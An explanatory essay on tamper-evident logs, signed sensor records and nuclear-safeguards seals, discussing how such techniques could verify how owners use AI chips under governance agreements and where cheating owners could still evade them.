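# Tamper-evident logs and signed usage records as digital seals for AI chips

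## What a seal shows and what a log shows

A tamper-evident log is a digital record built so that a checker can detect later changes to it, though it does not prevent them. Each new entry is stored with a short fingerprint of everything recorded before it, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprints that follow. People have used such logs since the early 1990s to date documents and to keep evidence for investigations. Researchers in AI governance now propose using them to record how companies use AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models.

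*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes reports from AI chips that could cover how much computation the chips did, which other chips they worked with and where they were. The verifier, meaning a regulator, inspector or treaty partner, would use these reports to check, for example, that a training run stayed under an agreed size. But the owner, meaning the company or state that has the chip, may want the records to mislead, and it keeps the chip in its own building for years, with tools and staff at hand. O'Gara and colleagues expect some actors to have strong incentives to evade these mechanisms, and they want protection against attackers as capable as a state.

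### The physical seal

Inspectors faced a version of this problem with containers long before computers. A seal, often just a numbered loop of wire, preserves evidence that a container has been opened. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), Johnston, who led a team testing seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, contrasts seals with locks, which delay intruders, and burglar alarms, which summon guards while the intruder is still inside. Johnston also objects to calling seals "tamper-proof" or even "tamper-resistant", because many break easily and their value lies in being hard to repair.

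Tamper resistance blocks or slows an intrusion, while tamper evidence lets a later inspector find out that one took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that verifiers of AI chips should ask for tamper evidence, on the model of nuclear inspections, and give up on absolute tamper-proofing.

Somebody has to examine evidence of tampering, and they need something to compare it with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep declared nuclear material in peaceful use, classifies a seal check as a yes-or-no test for evidence of tampering. Getting the answer right depends on knowing what the intact seal looked like. Johnston's group took casts of clay seal impressions, using only materials available in antiquity, and stamped counterfeits from the casts. Volunteers who tried to pick out the fakes were wrong nearly a third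 of the time. The casts had shrunk as they dried, so the counterfeits were 7.5 to 9.5 percent too small on average, which is easy to miss without a genuine impression alongside. Johnston reports that modern inspectors rarely get a reference seal either.

His team also studied 244 modern designs, 46 of them in use for nuclear safeguards. They defeated every one, meaning they could remove the seal and put it or a counterfeit back without detection. The average attack took 1.4 minutes for attackers who had practised. Johnston found simple countermeasures for about 60 percent of the attacks, and many of these were changes in how people install and check the seal. The result is therefore evidence of careless use at least as much as of weak devices.

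Johnston argues that most seals detect an opening well enough but store the alarm poorly until inspection, so an intruder can erase it or fit a fresh counterfeit. His remedy, which he calls anti-evidence, is a seal that holds a secret value and destroys it as soon as the container is opened. The intruder then has no alarm to erase and cannot restore a value they never knew. If the secret is four bytes long, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 4.3 billion.

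### Hash, signature and chain

The digital counterpart of a seal has three parts, each with a rough physical equivalent. The hash chain corresponds to the material that breaks visibly, the signature to the maker's mark that a counterfeiter has to copy, and the latest hash, held by an outside party, to the inspector's reference seal.

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) require that a hash function be easy to compute and that finding two different inputs with the same output be infeasible. SHA-256, a common choice, turns any file into 256 bits. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated output and the comparison is exact, so a hash has no equivalent of a seal that is slightly too small. The verifier has to specify the function, though, because, as Haber and Stornetta point out, a dishonest party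 may choose one that makes it easy to find different inputs with the same output.

A digital signature is a tag on a message that only the holder of a secret signing key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the message was signed with that key, but not that the message is true or that the rightful holder still has sole use of the key.

A hash chain joins entries together. Each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

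hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, the two bars mean "joined end to end", and h₀ is a starting value that everyone knows. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash, called the log head, commits its maker to every entry so far, in order. An owner can hand over the head today without revealing the entries, and show them later to a verifier who recomputes the hashes.

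### Three days on one chip

Suppose a treaty forbids training on more than 1,000 linked chips, and a chip writes one log entry a day and signs the log head each evening. Monday's entry is "20 hours busy, linked to 8 chips" (hash 5c1a), Tuesday's is "24 hours busy, linked to 4,096 chips" (hash e07d), and Wednesday's is "6 hours busy, linked to 8 chips" (hash 94b2). The hashes are invented and cut to four characters. The log head on Wednesday evening is the latest hash, 94b2.

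On Thursday the owner changes Tuesday's "4,096" to "8". Hashing the altered entry together with Monday's hash now gives 3f68. What the verifier notices depends on what else the owner changes.

| What the owner does | Recomputing the chain | Checking the chip's signature on the head | Comparing with a head that an outsider holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits Tuesday's entry only | Fails at Tuesday: 3f68, not e07d | Passes, since the stored head is still 94b2 | Passes, for the same reason |
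| Edits the entry and Tuesday's hash | Fails at Wednesday | Passes | Passes |
| Edits the entry and recomputes every later hash, giving a new head, a1d9 | Passes | Fails: the chip signed 94b2 | Fails: the outsider has 94b2 |
| Does all that and signs a1d9 with the chip's stolen key | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The owner could also try rewording Tuesday's entry until a version that still claims 8 chips hashes to e07d. A four-character hash has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could find such a version by trial and error. A real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters, which makes the search infeasible.

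Anyone with the file can recompute the chain because nothing in it is secret. A chain stored entirely on the owner's disk therefore protects against accidents and clumsy edits, but hardly at all against the owner. The signature helps only as long as the owner cannot get the key, which is inside a chip in the owner's building. Designs that regularly replace the key and erase the old one limit what a thief can re-sign. Only the comparison in the last column depends on something the owner does not have.

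### Placing the log head with outsiders

Anchoring means giving a log head to outsiders, so that nobody can rewrite the entries it covers without being noticed. The idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on dating documents. They began with the laboratory notebook, which has numbered pages sewn in, no blanks, and perhaps a notary's stamp. It persuades people because paper shows traces of tampering and because some other party has seen it. Someone can change a file on a disk without leaving a trace, so they looked for a way to date the data itself.

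In their scheme, a client sends a time-stamping service the hash of a document. The service returns a signed certificate with a sequence number, the time, the client's number and the hash. The certificate also contains linking information, which consists of the previous certificate's time, client number and document hash, and a hash of that certificate's own linking information. When the next request arrives, the service tells the first client who made it. Anyone who doubts the first client's certificate can then contact that next client, whose certificate must contain the disputed document's hash, and continue along the chain as far as they like.

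The service cannot post-date a certificate, because it would need data from requests not yet made. It also cannot feasibly back-date one, because other clients already hold the certificates that should contain the document's hash. A signature alone would not prevent false dates, since a service that colludes with its client can sign any date. Haber and Stornetta identify one remaining spoof, a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger that one anticipates". This is the forgery in the last row of the table, an internally consistent chain made by somebody who has the key.

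Publishing the head of a log, the hash that depends on every entry so far, makes later changes to those entries detectable. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that proving a document existed before some moment requires an observable event that depends on the document, while proving it was created after some moment requires the document to refer to something that could not have been predicted earlier. A verifier could do both for a chip's log by sending the chip a fresh random number to record and collecting the head afterwards. Any entries recorded after the random number and covered by that head must have been written between those two times.

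For the observable event they suggested newspaper advertisements, which libraries in many places keep on microfilm. The practice had begun by then or very soon after. In a June 1994 message, which May (1994) forwarded to a mailing list in *coming soon*, Haber wrote that he and his colleagues had published their weekly hash in the national edition of the Sunday *New York Times* "for over two years now", among the Public and Commercial Notices. One printed value could stand for any number of documents, because a tree of hashes had combined them first. Certificate Transparency, the public log of web certificates, uses the same kind of tree. *Long-lived digital integrity using short-lived hash functions* (Haber, 2006) reports that a company called Surety has sold the service since 1995. Surety's web page *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* states that customers can check a time-stamp against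 the printed value without any help from the company. This is a sales claim, but it follows from the design, because customers can do the check with a hash function and an old newspaper.

If an owner can choose witnesses other than a newspaper, the owner could choose accomplices. Haber and Stornetta's second scheme prevents this by feeding the document's hash into a generator that selects k witnesses, all of whom must sign. If half of all possible witnesses are corrupt and k is 80, a forger has to try about 2⁸⁰ documents, on average, to find one whose witnesses are all accomplices.

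An anchor protects only the entries made before it, so with weekly publication, an owner who has the signing key can still rewrite up to a week of entries. By the time Haber wrote in 1994, Bellcore, where he and Stornetta worked, had spun off Surety, and the plan was to close the hash trees at intervals of less than a minute.

Hash functions can also become insecure over time, which matters for records that a treaty partner may want to reopen many years later. Surety first used two functions in parallel, MD5 and SHA-1, and replaced both in 2005 after researchers found new attacks on them. An old time-stamp remains valid after such a change if somebody time-stamps the document together with its old certificate under the new function before the old one is broken. Re-stamping the certificate alone, as the 1991 paper proposed, does not work, because a forger who later finds a second document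 with the same old hash could claim the original date for it.

### Five failures

Haber and Stornetta wrote that time-stamping helps most with "tamper-unpredictable" records. When these records are written, nobody knows which ones will turn out to be incriminating or how they would need to be changed, and by the time someone does know, it is too late to change them undetected. A company's ordinary correspondence fits that description. The usage record of an AI chip may not, because an owner who plans to break an agreement knows from the start which entries will be incriminating and can act before they are written.

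A verifier can judge any scheme for logging chip use by which of five problems it would catch: alteration, truncation, split views, omission and false entries. Cryptography deals directly with alteration. It can deal with truncation and split views with additional mechanisms, but it does almost nothing about omission and false entries.

Alteration means changing an existing entry, for example from 4,096 linked chips to 8. A verifier can use the chain to detect this once they have a genuine head, authenticated by a signature or an anchor.

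Truncation means cutting off the end of a log. For example, the owner hands over Monday's entry with Monday's signed head and claims that the chip has been in storage since. The hashes are correct and the signature is genuine, because the chip did sign that head on Monday evening. To detect any missing entries, the verifier needs a later anchor, or a counter in the chip that only goes up and that the owner cannot reset. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, includes a check for missing entries in its definition of a tamper-evident log. Auditors challenge an untrusted logger, which has to prove that particular events are still present and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw before.

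In a split view, an owner shows different logs to different readers. An owner who has extracted the chip's key could send the national regulator a log that includes the 4,096-chip run and a treaty partner a log that omits it. Each chain would be valid and would match the heads its reader has collected, so the readers could detect the deception only by comparing heads with each other. Engineers call this exchange gossip. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) note in *Think Global, Act Local* that most proposed systems rely on gossip, but that the few existing protocols were not suited for near-term deployment. They were discussing logs with very many users. Two treaty partners who trust each other could compare heads by telephone, though an owner might manage to stop them from communicating.

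An omission is an event that never enters the log. For example, the owner might run the chip for a week with the recording software disabled, or train on chips that no registry lists. Haber and Stornetta observe that a company that time-stamps a daily log of its documents could later determine whether any had been destroyed, but this covers only documents that reached the log. Requiring an entry every hour would make a gap a warning sign, but the owner could fill the gap with "idle" entries. Attestation, a signed statement by the device about the firmware it runs, can show the verifier whether the recorder was the expected one, if the signing key is safe.

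A log entry can be false when it is written. For example, a chip may run for 24 hours while its owner tampers with the reading on its way to the log, so the log records only 6 hours. Hashing, signing and anchoring then preserve the false entry. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, link traffic and power use, which a governance scheme could adapt. He rates that approach the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters and their designers meant them for debugging.

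Nuclear inspectors face the same problem of records that are intact but false. In one concealment method that the IAEA describes, a diverter removes declared material without changing the accounting records. This makes the records false, and inspectors can find out only by measuring the containers and comparing the results with the records.

Crosby and Wallach's threat model has a similar limit. Their logs protect events recorded before the logger becomes dishonest, even if nobody knows when that happens. But Crosby and Wallach assume that the clients submitting the events are honest. On an AI chip, the owner may control both the logger and the source of the events, and may have been dishonest from the start.

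A physical seal closes a boundary that anything leaving the container has to cross, whereas a hash chain covers only the entries that somebody feeds into it. To catch omissions and false entries, the verifier needs either a physical boundary around the counter, the recorder and the signing key, or a measurement that does not depend on them. A physical boundary brings back the problems Johnston describes, which are counterfeits, erased alarms and inspectors with no reference to compare against.

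## Electronic seals and signed sensors in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors already have a device, the IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), whose sensor, recorder and cryptographic key share one sealed case. It consists of a loop of optical fibre and a small electronic unit. An inspector threads the fibre through the fittings that hold a container shut and connects both ends to the unit, which sends pulses of light round the loop at short intervals. Opening the container requires disconnecting or cutting the fibre, which stops the light from returning to the unit. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, the unit records the time, date and duration of every opening in an encrypted internal memory.

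Unlike a wire seal, EOSS records the date of each opening, so the IAEA can let plant staff attach and detach the seal themselves. Inspectors later compare these records with the activities the operator declared. Any opening that doesn't match a declared activity, such as a fuel transfer, needs an explanation. The seal creates the entries automatically, so the operator can avoid one only by defeating the device or reaching the material without opening the loop.

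### Inside the seal

*Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) describes the parts common to electronic seals. One circuit monitors the loop and another detects tampering with the case. A microprocessor runs the seal's program, an event memory stores what happened, and an authentication unit computes a tag that lets the recipient check where the data came from. A portable computer reads the seal.

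The EOSS case has two compartments, according to *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The inner compartment holds every security-sensitive component, while the outer one holds the batteries and connectors, which makes repairs easier. The memory keeps its contents without power and records events on the case as well as on the loop, so an attempt to reach the log should itself produce an entry.

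The seal that EOSS replaced could store only ten time-stamped openings, which is very few if staff open a container every day. In 1998 the IAEA asked for room for 1,000 events, each with a time and a unique serial number. With serial numbers, a reader who finds entry 41 directly after entry 39 knows that one is missing.

To read the seal on site, an inspector connects a computer and passes a challenge-response check by correctly answering a new question from the seal. The seal then sends its events with their tags, and the computer checks each tag. If a tag does not match, someone changed the data in transit or it came from another device.

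EOSS uses secret-key cryptography, in which one key both makes the tag and checks it. The Sandia slides specify 3-DES, an older standard cipher, with 128-bit keys. The summary of a 2002 workshop at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where a developer demonstrated the seal, describes a tag computed with a hash function. With either method, anyone who can check a record can also forge one. Keith Tolk, who presented the IAEA's requirements at the workshop, explained that this makes every computer that verifies the data critical to security. The IAEA preferred public-key signatures, because the checking key can be public and inspectors only have to make sure that nobody replaces it. Participants doubted, however, that a battery-powered seal like EOSS could handle the extra computation.

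Tolk also described a rule that unattended equipment must authenticate its data before the data leave a sealed, tamper-indicating enclosure. The computers and cables outside can then be ordinary commercial products, since nobody can use them to change a reading unnoticed. A designer of chip logs who followed this rule would put the signing circuit next to the counter, inside the same boundary, and leave the server and its operating system outside.

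### Radio reports and silence

Sandia developed the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) for sites with many containers to monitor, such as dry stores of spent fuel. Each seal has its own fibre loop and sends authenticated, encrypted messages by radio to a central unit called a translator, which stores and forwards them. Inspectors therefore need to make fewer visits. Haddal, Blair and Finch report in *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)* that by 2016 the RMSA had passed the IAEA's certification and a company was manufacturing it.

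The published specifications of the two seals differ most in the kind of key they use. Hymel's figures for the RMSA come partly from a list of requirements for active (self-powered) seals.

| | EOSS | RMSA |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre loop | IAEA requirement of 1998: up to 100 metres | Up to 50 metres |
| Authentication | 3-DES with a 128-bit secret key | ECDSA, a public-key signature, with a 233-bit key |
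| Encryption | Encrypted memory | AES with a 128-bit key |
| Battery life | 3 years | 5 years or more (Hymel); 4 to 5 years (Sandia slides) |
| Who can check a record | Holders of the secret key, who could also forge one | Anyone with the public key |

An elliptic-curve key, the kind ECDSA uses, has to be about twice as long as a symmetric key to give the same strength, so the key lengths cannot be compared directly.

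The RMSA sends a message when somebody opens a seal, and it also sends state-of-health messages, which are routine reports on the seal's condition. Without these reports, the operator could shield the antenna, open the container and close it again, and the inspectorate would receive no message, just as if the seal had stayed closed. If a report is due every hour and none comes, the inspectorate knows that something has happened to the seal, the radio link or the translator.

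The operator cannot forge a missing report without the signing key. If each report contains a time or a serial number, replaying an old one fails, and deleting one leaves a gap in the sequence.

Reports can also go missing for innocent reasons, such as a flat battery or radio interference, so a missing report is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering. The more often reports fail in normal operation, the weaker the evidence from a missing one. If one in fifty fails, an operator could hide a short opening of the loop among the failures. After a gap, an inspector can read the RMSA's local memory to see whether the loop opened during that time. The Brookhaven workshop called state of health a growing concern, as the IAEA was adding remote systems without a standard format for state-of-health messages or a standard way to review them.

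### Cameras

In 2016 the IAEA had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. Most of the seals were simple. The agency distributed and checked about 16,000 single-use metal cap seals a year. By an estimate in the Sandia slides, it used about 30,000 passive seals and only 2,000 active ones a year around 2006.

The IAEA's current cameras take still pictures at intervals of one second to ten minutes or more. According to the Sandia slides, the interval must be shorter than the fastest possible removal of the material would take. Inspectors also need two pictures of a moving item to tell which way it went.

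Three layers of cryptography protect the authenticity and confidentiality of the pictures, and the camera has several layers of physical protection inside a tamper-indicating housing. The unit at its centre, which the IAEA calls the secure surveillance core, encloses the critical electronics, the optical sensor and the cryptographic keys, and an active mechanism detects attempts to get in. Because the sensor and the keys are in the same enclosure, an operator cannot cut a cable between them and feed old pictures to the signing circuit.

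An operator could still put a false scene in front of the lens. Haddal and colleagues note that conventional cryptographic authentication cannot detect this, because the camera signs a false scene just as it signs a real one. Sandia has been researching a remedy for cameras that view hazardous areas from several metres away. The inspector varies the position, colour, brightness and timing of lights that shine on the scene. A recording made earlier would lack the right spots of light in the right order, just as a log made earlier would lack a fresh random number.

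### Who may read the data

The host of a camera or seal may also worry that the device sends out more than the two sides agreed. Cryptographers met this problem in the 1970s, when negotiators were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. The United States would bury seismographs in Soviet soil to detect underground explosions, and the Soviet Union would presumably do the same in America. *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes why neither plain nor encrypted transmission would work. If the instrument sent plain readings, the host country could replace them with readings that showed no explosion while it tested a bomb. Encryption would prevent that, but then the host could not tell whether the instrument was also sending intelligence.

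Under one proposal, the monitoring country would hand over each month's key when the month ended, so that the host could decrypt its own recordings of the traffic. Adleman and Rivest reported that a month was too long to wait, and that more frequent handovers made managing the keys unacceptably risky. They tentatively credited the scheme to Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that the host could not have the key in advance because, with a single key, anyone who could read the messages could also forge them.

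Public-key cryptography separates the ability to encode messages from the ability to decode them. The instrument keeps a secret key for encoding, and the host and the monitoring country both have the matching key for decoding. The host reads every message before forwarding it, and the monitoring country knows that only the instrument could have produced it.

Each message includes something the recipient expects, to show that it is genuine. In Simmons's example, the instrument adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encodes all 64 bits. A forger without the secret key can do no better than submit a random 64-bit value. The chance that this value decodes to something ending in 16 zeros is 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴, or 1 in 65,536, and each extra zero halves it.

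Simmons calls this authentication without secrecy. Today a designer would usually send the reading unencrypted with a signature attached, which has the same effect. The owner of an AI chip is in a similar position to the host of a seismograph, and may accept a signed report of chip use if they can read it and confirm that it contains no trade secrets. Reading the report may not be enough, though. Simmons also showed that some signature schemes allow many valid signatures for one message, and a dishonest signer can pass hidden information to an accomplice by choosing among them.

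The scheme protects the monitoring country from the host, but does not protect the host from the monitoring country. Whoever put the secret key into the seismograph could keep a copy and forge the record of an explosion, and a third country asked to judge the dispute could not tell whether the record was genuine. Simmons's solution, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, combines two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. A forgery then requires all the parties to collude, and no data need be secret from any of them. In a chip log, this would prevent either the owner or the regulator from fabricating an entry alone.

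Later monitoring schemes also let parties read data without being able to forge it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations of the treaty's monitoring network. For warhead inspections, Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) described the Red Box, a device that checks that data come from genuine monitoring equipment and signs them before the host sees them. The host can then review the data and remove sensitive parts, and the monitoring party can still trust the rest.

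Sandia has also tried to use instruments that belong to the plant operator. Its Enhanced Data Authentication System branches off the signal close to the operator's sensor and gives inspectors a trusted copy, while assuring the operator that nothing sensitive goes with it. Haddal and colleagues report a successful field trial at a working nuclear facility. The arrangement is relevant to anyone hoping to use the counters already in AI chips. It still depends on a trustworthy sensor, though, because the copy includes any error introduced before the branch.

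### Seals that erase a secret

An electronic seal stores an alarm in its event memory, and an intruder who gets into the case will want to delete it. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) describes five electronic prototypes of the anti-evidence seal, Johnston's remedy for this weakness.

One electronic seal, the Time Trap, costs $8 in parts and sits inside the container with a light sensor. Every minute it computes a short code from the time and a secret key, but it displays nothing while the container is closed. When the container opens, the device erases the key within microseconds and soon afterwards erases parts of the program that computes the codes. The display then permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute.

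An inspector who opens the container at 10:42 should therefore see 10:42 and the correct code. If an intruder opened it at 03:15, the display shows 03:15. The intruder could fit a counterfeit that displays whatever time the inspector arrives, but would not know the correct code for that time. The prototype's code is two letters from a set of 13, so a guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right, and the intruder gets only one guess. Inspectors can also report the time and code over an insecure line, because altering a correct report could only make an untouched seal look opened.

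These odds are modest, and the prototype's key has only 65,535 possible values. About 400 keys would produce the one code the display shows, so an intruder who knows the program and sees that code has about a 1 in 400 chance of picking the right key. A second code from the same key would narrow the choice to two or three. Keeping the display blank until the container opens therefore helps protect the key, and a serious device would need a longer one.

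The same principle can protect a signing key. At the Brookhaven workshop, Tony Capel outlined an instrument that creates its private key internally, can wipe it, and erases it at the end of its life. An intruder who triggers the wipe may still find the event memory but can no longer sign an altered version of it. Some logging software erases old keys on a schedule for a related reason.

Anti-evidence seals can also show whether an inspector did the inspection, because if headquarters does not reveal the expected value, the inspector has to look at the seal to report it. People do skip inspections. In 2007, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a US Air Force crew flew six live nuclear warheads across the country by mistake after several people had skipped inspections that should have caught the error.

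### Attacks and ageing

Electronics did little to protect the seals that Johnston's team attacked. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.10, and each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds. The team defeated half of the 244 designs in 43 seconds or less. Devising a successful attack took 2.3 hours on average, but no more than 12 minutes in half of the cases. None of the seals the team had seen, including those in nuclear use, required a high-tech attack. These figures describe the whole group of seals as people used them at the time, so they do not establish how EOSS would perform.

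Haddal and colleagues mention that Sandia assessed EOSS for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, but they don't give the findings. The IAEA requires third-party vulnerability assessments, but participants in the 2002 workshop heard that it was not yet fully enforcing the rule. They also worried that seals and cameras could wait for months in a member state before coming under the IAEA's control, which would give somebody time to open and study them. Marius Stein argued that users cause most security failures, and asked how far the IAEA could rely on employees who are citizens of the inspected country.

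Age is a further problem, because nuclear stores outlast electronics. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested seals for a Russian store of fissile material with a planned life of 50 years. The electronic tags often failed when exposed to static discharge, and the laboratory expected that their reader and software might become obsolete long before the store closed. It recommended the metal cup seal instead. At the Brookhaven workshop, some participants thought even a ten-year test was too long, because manufacturers often supported equipment for only five to seven years.

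Germany had similar concerns about EOSS. In *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, Smartt, Brotz and colleagues examined the seal's use from reactor operation through spent fuel removal to decommissioning, and looked for upgrades that would keep it reliable for another decade. AI chips have shorter working lives than fuel stores, but a verifier might need to check their signed records many years after the hardware is gone.

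### Material outside the seal

A seal covers one opening, and the rest of the container may be easier to get through. According to the Sandia slides, containment matters as much as the seal that closes it and has received too little attention. One method they give for verifying a container that someone else owns is to scan its welds with electric currents and compare the result with an earlier scan, since cutting or re-welding changes the pattern. Anti-evidence seals can also help, because a light or motion sensor inside the container can respond to a hole in the wall as well as to an open lid.

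An intact seal does not show what was in the container when somebody closed it, so the IAEA combines seals with cameras and radiation detectors. When a plant moves spent fuel from a cooling pond to a storage silo, a neutron detector travels on the cask to show that nobody has altered its contents. Gamma detectors then monitor the silo during loading, and cameras record the movement.

In *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2017), Finch, Smartt and Haddal discuss a planned Swedish repository where staff will seal and unseal casks almost daily for decades. Sending an inspector each time would be a heavy burden, so they consider letting the operator apply, check and remove the seals. They also point out that inspectors cannot re-verify a canister once it is underground. If the operator cheats with the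 seal, the record may be the only evidence left.

Seals and cameras provide no record of material that never enters a sealed container or passes a camera. An operator could run a reactor at higher power than declared and keep the extra plutonium out of sealed storage. To detect this, the IAEA can calculate a research reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water. If the result is higher than the declared power, inspectors have reason to investigate, even if every seal is intact.

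## Forward-secure logs on a computer that may be taken over

An intruder who takes over a computer usually wants to remove traces of the break-in from its logs. Forward-secure logs often change the key that authenticates entries, which limits what an intruder who steals the key can forge. The computer derives each new key from the old one, then erases the old one, so an intruder finds only the current key and cannot use it to forge older entries.

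Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, of the University of California, San Diego, first defined this property for audit logs in 1997 and called it forward integrity. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) gave a complete protocol with the same property for an untrusted machine that keeps the log and only occasionally contacts a trusted one. One of its examples is an electronic wallet, such as a smart card, that a customer carries and a bank's computer checks from time to time. The wallet has some physical protection, which will stop most attackers but not all. The bank wants a log of tampering attempts that is still reliable after one succeeds.

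### A new key for every entry

The machine starts by choosing a random secret, A₀, and sending it to the trusted party in encrypted form. For each entry j, it then takes five steps:

1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret, Aⱼ, and the type of entry, and encrypts the entry's data.
2. It extends the hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ || encrypted dataⱼ || typeⱼ).
3. It computes a message authentication code (MAC) on the new chain value: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). This is a secret-key tag like those on EOSS records.
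4. It writes the type, the encrypted data, Yⱼ and Zⱼ to the log.
5. It computes the next secret, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

The trusted party can compute every later secret from A₀, so it can check every code and read every entry. It can also let an auditor read a single entry by giving them that entry's encryption key. The auditor cannot alter the entry, because it is infeasible to compute Aⱼ from the encryption key.

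Suppose an intruder takes over just after entry 50, when the machine holds A₅₁ and no older secrets. To change entry 30, the intruder has to recompute the chain values Y₃₀ to Y₅₀, which is easy, and the codes Z₃₀ to Z₅₀, which requires A₃₀ to A₅₀. Getting A₅₀ from A₅₁ means finding an input that hashes to A₅₁, which is infeasible, and getting any older secret means inverting the hash at least once more. The intruder can still compute A₅₂ and all later secrets, and so can write anything from entry 51 onwards. If the takeover comes slightly earlier, before step 5, the intruder also gets A₅₀ and can alter entry 50.

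All this depends on the machine erasing its old secrets. Schneier and Kelsey assume it can, but a forgotten copy of A₀ in a backup would expose the whole log.

As with EOSS, whoever can check the codes can also forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this by using public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it.

Cryptography cannot stop an intruder from deleting the log file. According to Schneier and Kelsey, preventing deletion requires hardware that never overwrites what it has recorded, such as a write-once disk or a printer. They mention Cliff Stoll, who hunted an intruder in the 1980s and attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The protocol can only ensure that the trusted party notices a deletion the next time the machine connects to it.

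The trusted party can notice that a whole log has vanished only if it knew the log existed. The machine therefore registers each log before using it and waits for a reply. If no valid reply arrives in time, the machine records the failure in the log and closes it. An intruder who later deletes everything cannot claim that registration failed, because a failed registration would have left that record in the log. When a log ends normally, the machine writes a closing entry and erases the last secret, so nobody can add to the log afterward.

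### Cutting off the end

Forward integrity does not protect against truncation, as Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) point out in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*. If an intruder deletes entries 41 to 50, which record the break-in, they cannot write a new entry 41 or a closing entry in its place, because A₄₁ is gone. But an open log has no closing entry, so a copy that stops at entry 40 looks the same as a log that has only reached entry 40.

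Di Ma and Gene Tsudik proposed a remedy in 2007, which they called forward-secure sequential aggregate authentication. The machine keeps a single tag for the whole log and updates it with every entry. In a simple version, the tag is

hᵢ₊₁ = MAC(kᵢ₊₁, entryᵢ₊₁ || hᵢ)

where kᵢ₊₁ is the key for the new entry, and the machine deletes hᵢ as soon as it has computed hᵢ₊₁. After entry 50 it holds only h₅₀. To present the first 40 entries as the complete log, the intruder would need h₄₀, which the machine has deleted and which nobody can recover from h₅₀.

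The remedy fails if someone has saved an old tag. An intruder with a copy of h₄₀ can put it back, and the shortened log passes the check. The machine's owner could save a copy every hour if the tag is stored where the owner can read it. Also, with a single tag, the verifier learns that something has changed but not which entry.

### Entries lost in a crash

Computers hold new data in temporary memory before writing it to disk, so a power loss erases the newest log entries. It can also interrupt a key update after the old key is deleted but before the new one is written. A verifier has to accept some missing entries after a crash, because a verifier who treated every such loss as tampering would accuse many people whose machines had only crashed.

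In 2017 Erik-Oliver Blass and Guevara Noubir showed that an intruder can exploit this tolerance by removing the incriminating entries and then crashing the machine, so that the damage looks accidental. They found that every existing secure logging scheme was vulnerable. Avizheh and colleagues describe how many entries the verifier must accept as lost or damaged. If temporary memory holds up to 100 entries, the 100 before the apparent end of the log may be damaged and another 100 may never have reached the disk. The verifier cannot draw conclusions from gaps anywhere in those 200 entries.

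Blass and Noubir's own scheme, SLiC, encrypts the entries and stores them in a secret, shuffled order, so an intruder does not know which ones to remove. This works against somebody who sees the disk only once, but an insider who can look at it after every new entry can compare successive versions and work out where the entries are. SLiC is also awkward to use, since searching for a word means decrypting and reordering the entire log.

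Avizheh and colleagues prove that no scheme can resist such an insider if the verifier's secret key is the only protection. They therefore assume that the machine has a small protected memory that the insider can read only after compromising the machine. This memory holds two keys, one that changes with every log entry and one that changes at random intervals.

Suppose the insider removes the last 30 entries, damages the fast key and crashes the machine. The damage looks plausible because a crash could easily interrupt the fast key's update. The slow key changes less often, so it would usually survive a real crash intact. The insider cannot restore its earlier value, so if it has changed since the entry where the log now ends, the verifier can tell that the log was once longer. The insider can still pass off the removal of entries written since the slow key last changed as crash damage.

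An AI chip's owner controls its power supply and can easily make it crash. Because data centres also have real outages, a faked crash could be mistaken for one, much as a short opening of an RMSA seal could be mistaken for lost radio messages. Outside anchors limit how much an owner can blame on a crash, because the owner handed over the head after writing the entries it covers. If those entries are missing, the owner has lost or withheld them.

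### Logging software in use

systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux computers, also collects their log messages in a journal. Its Forward Secure Sealing option seals the journal at regular intervals with a key that changes each time, and the administrator keeps a separate verification key on another device. An intruder can still change messages that arrived after the last seal.

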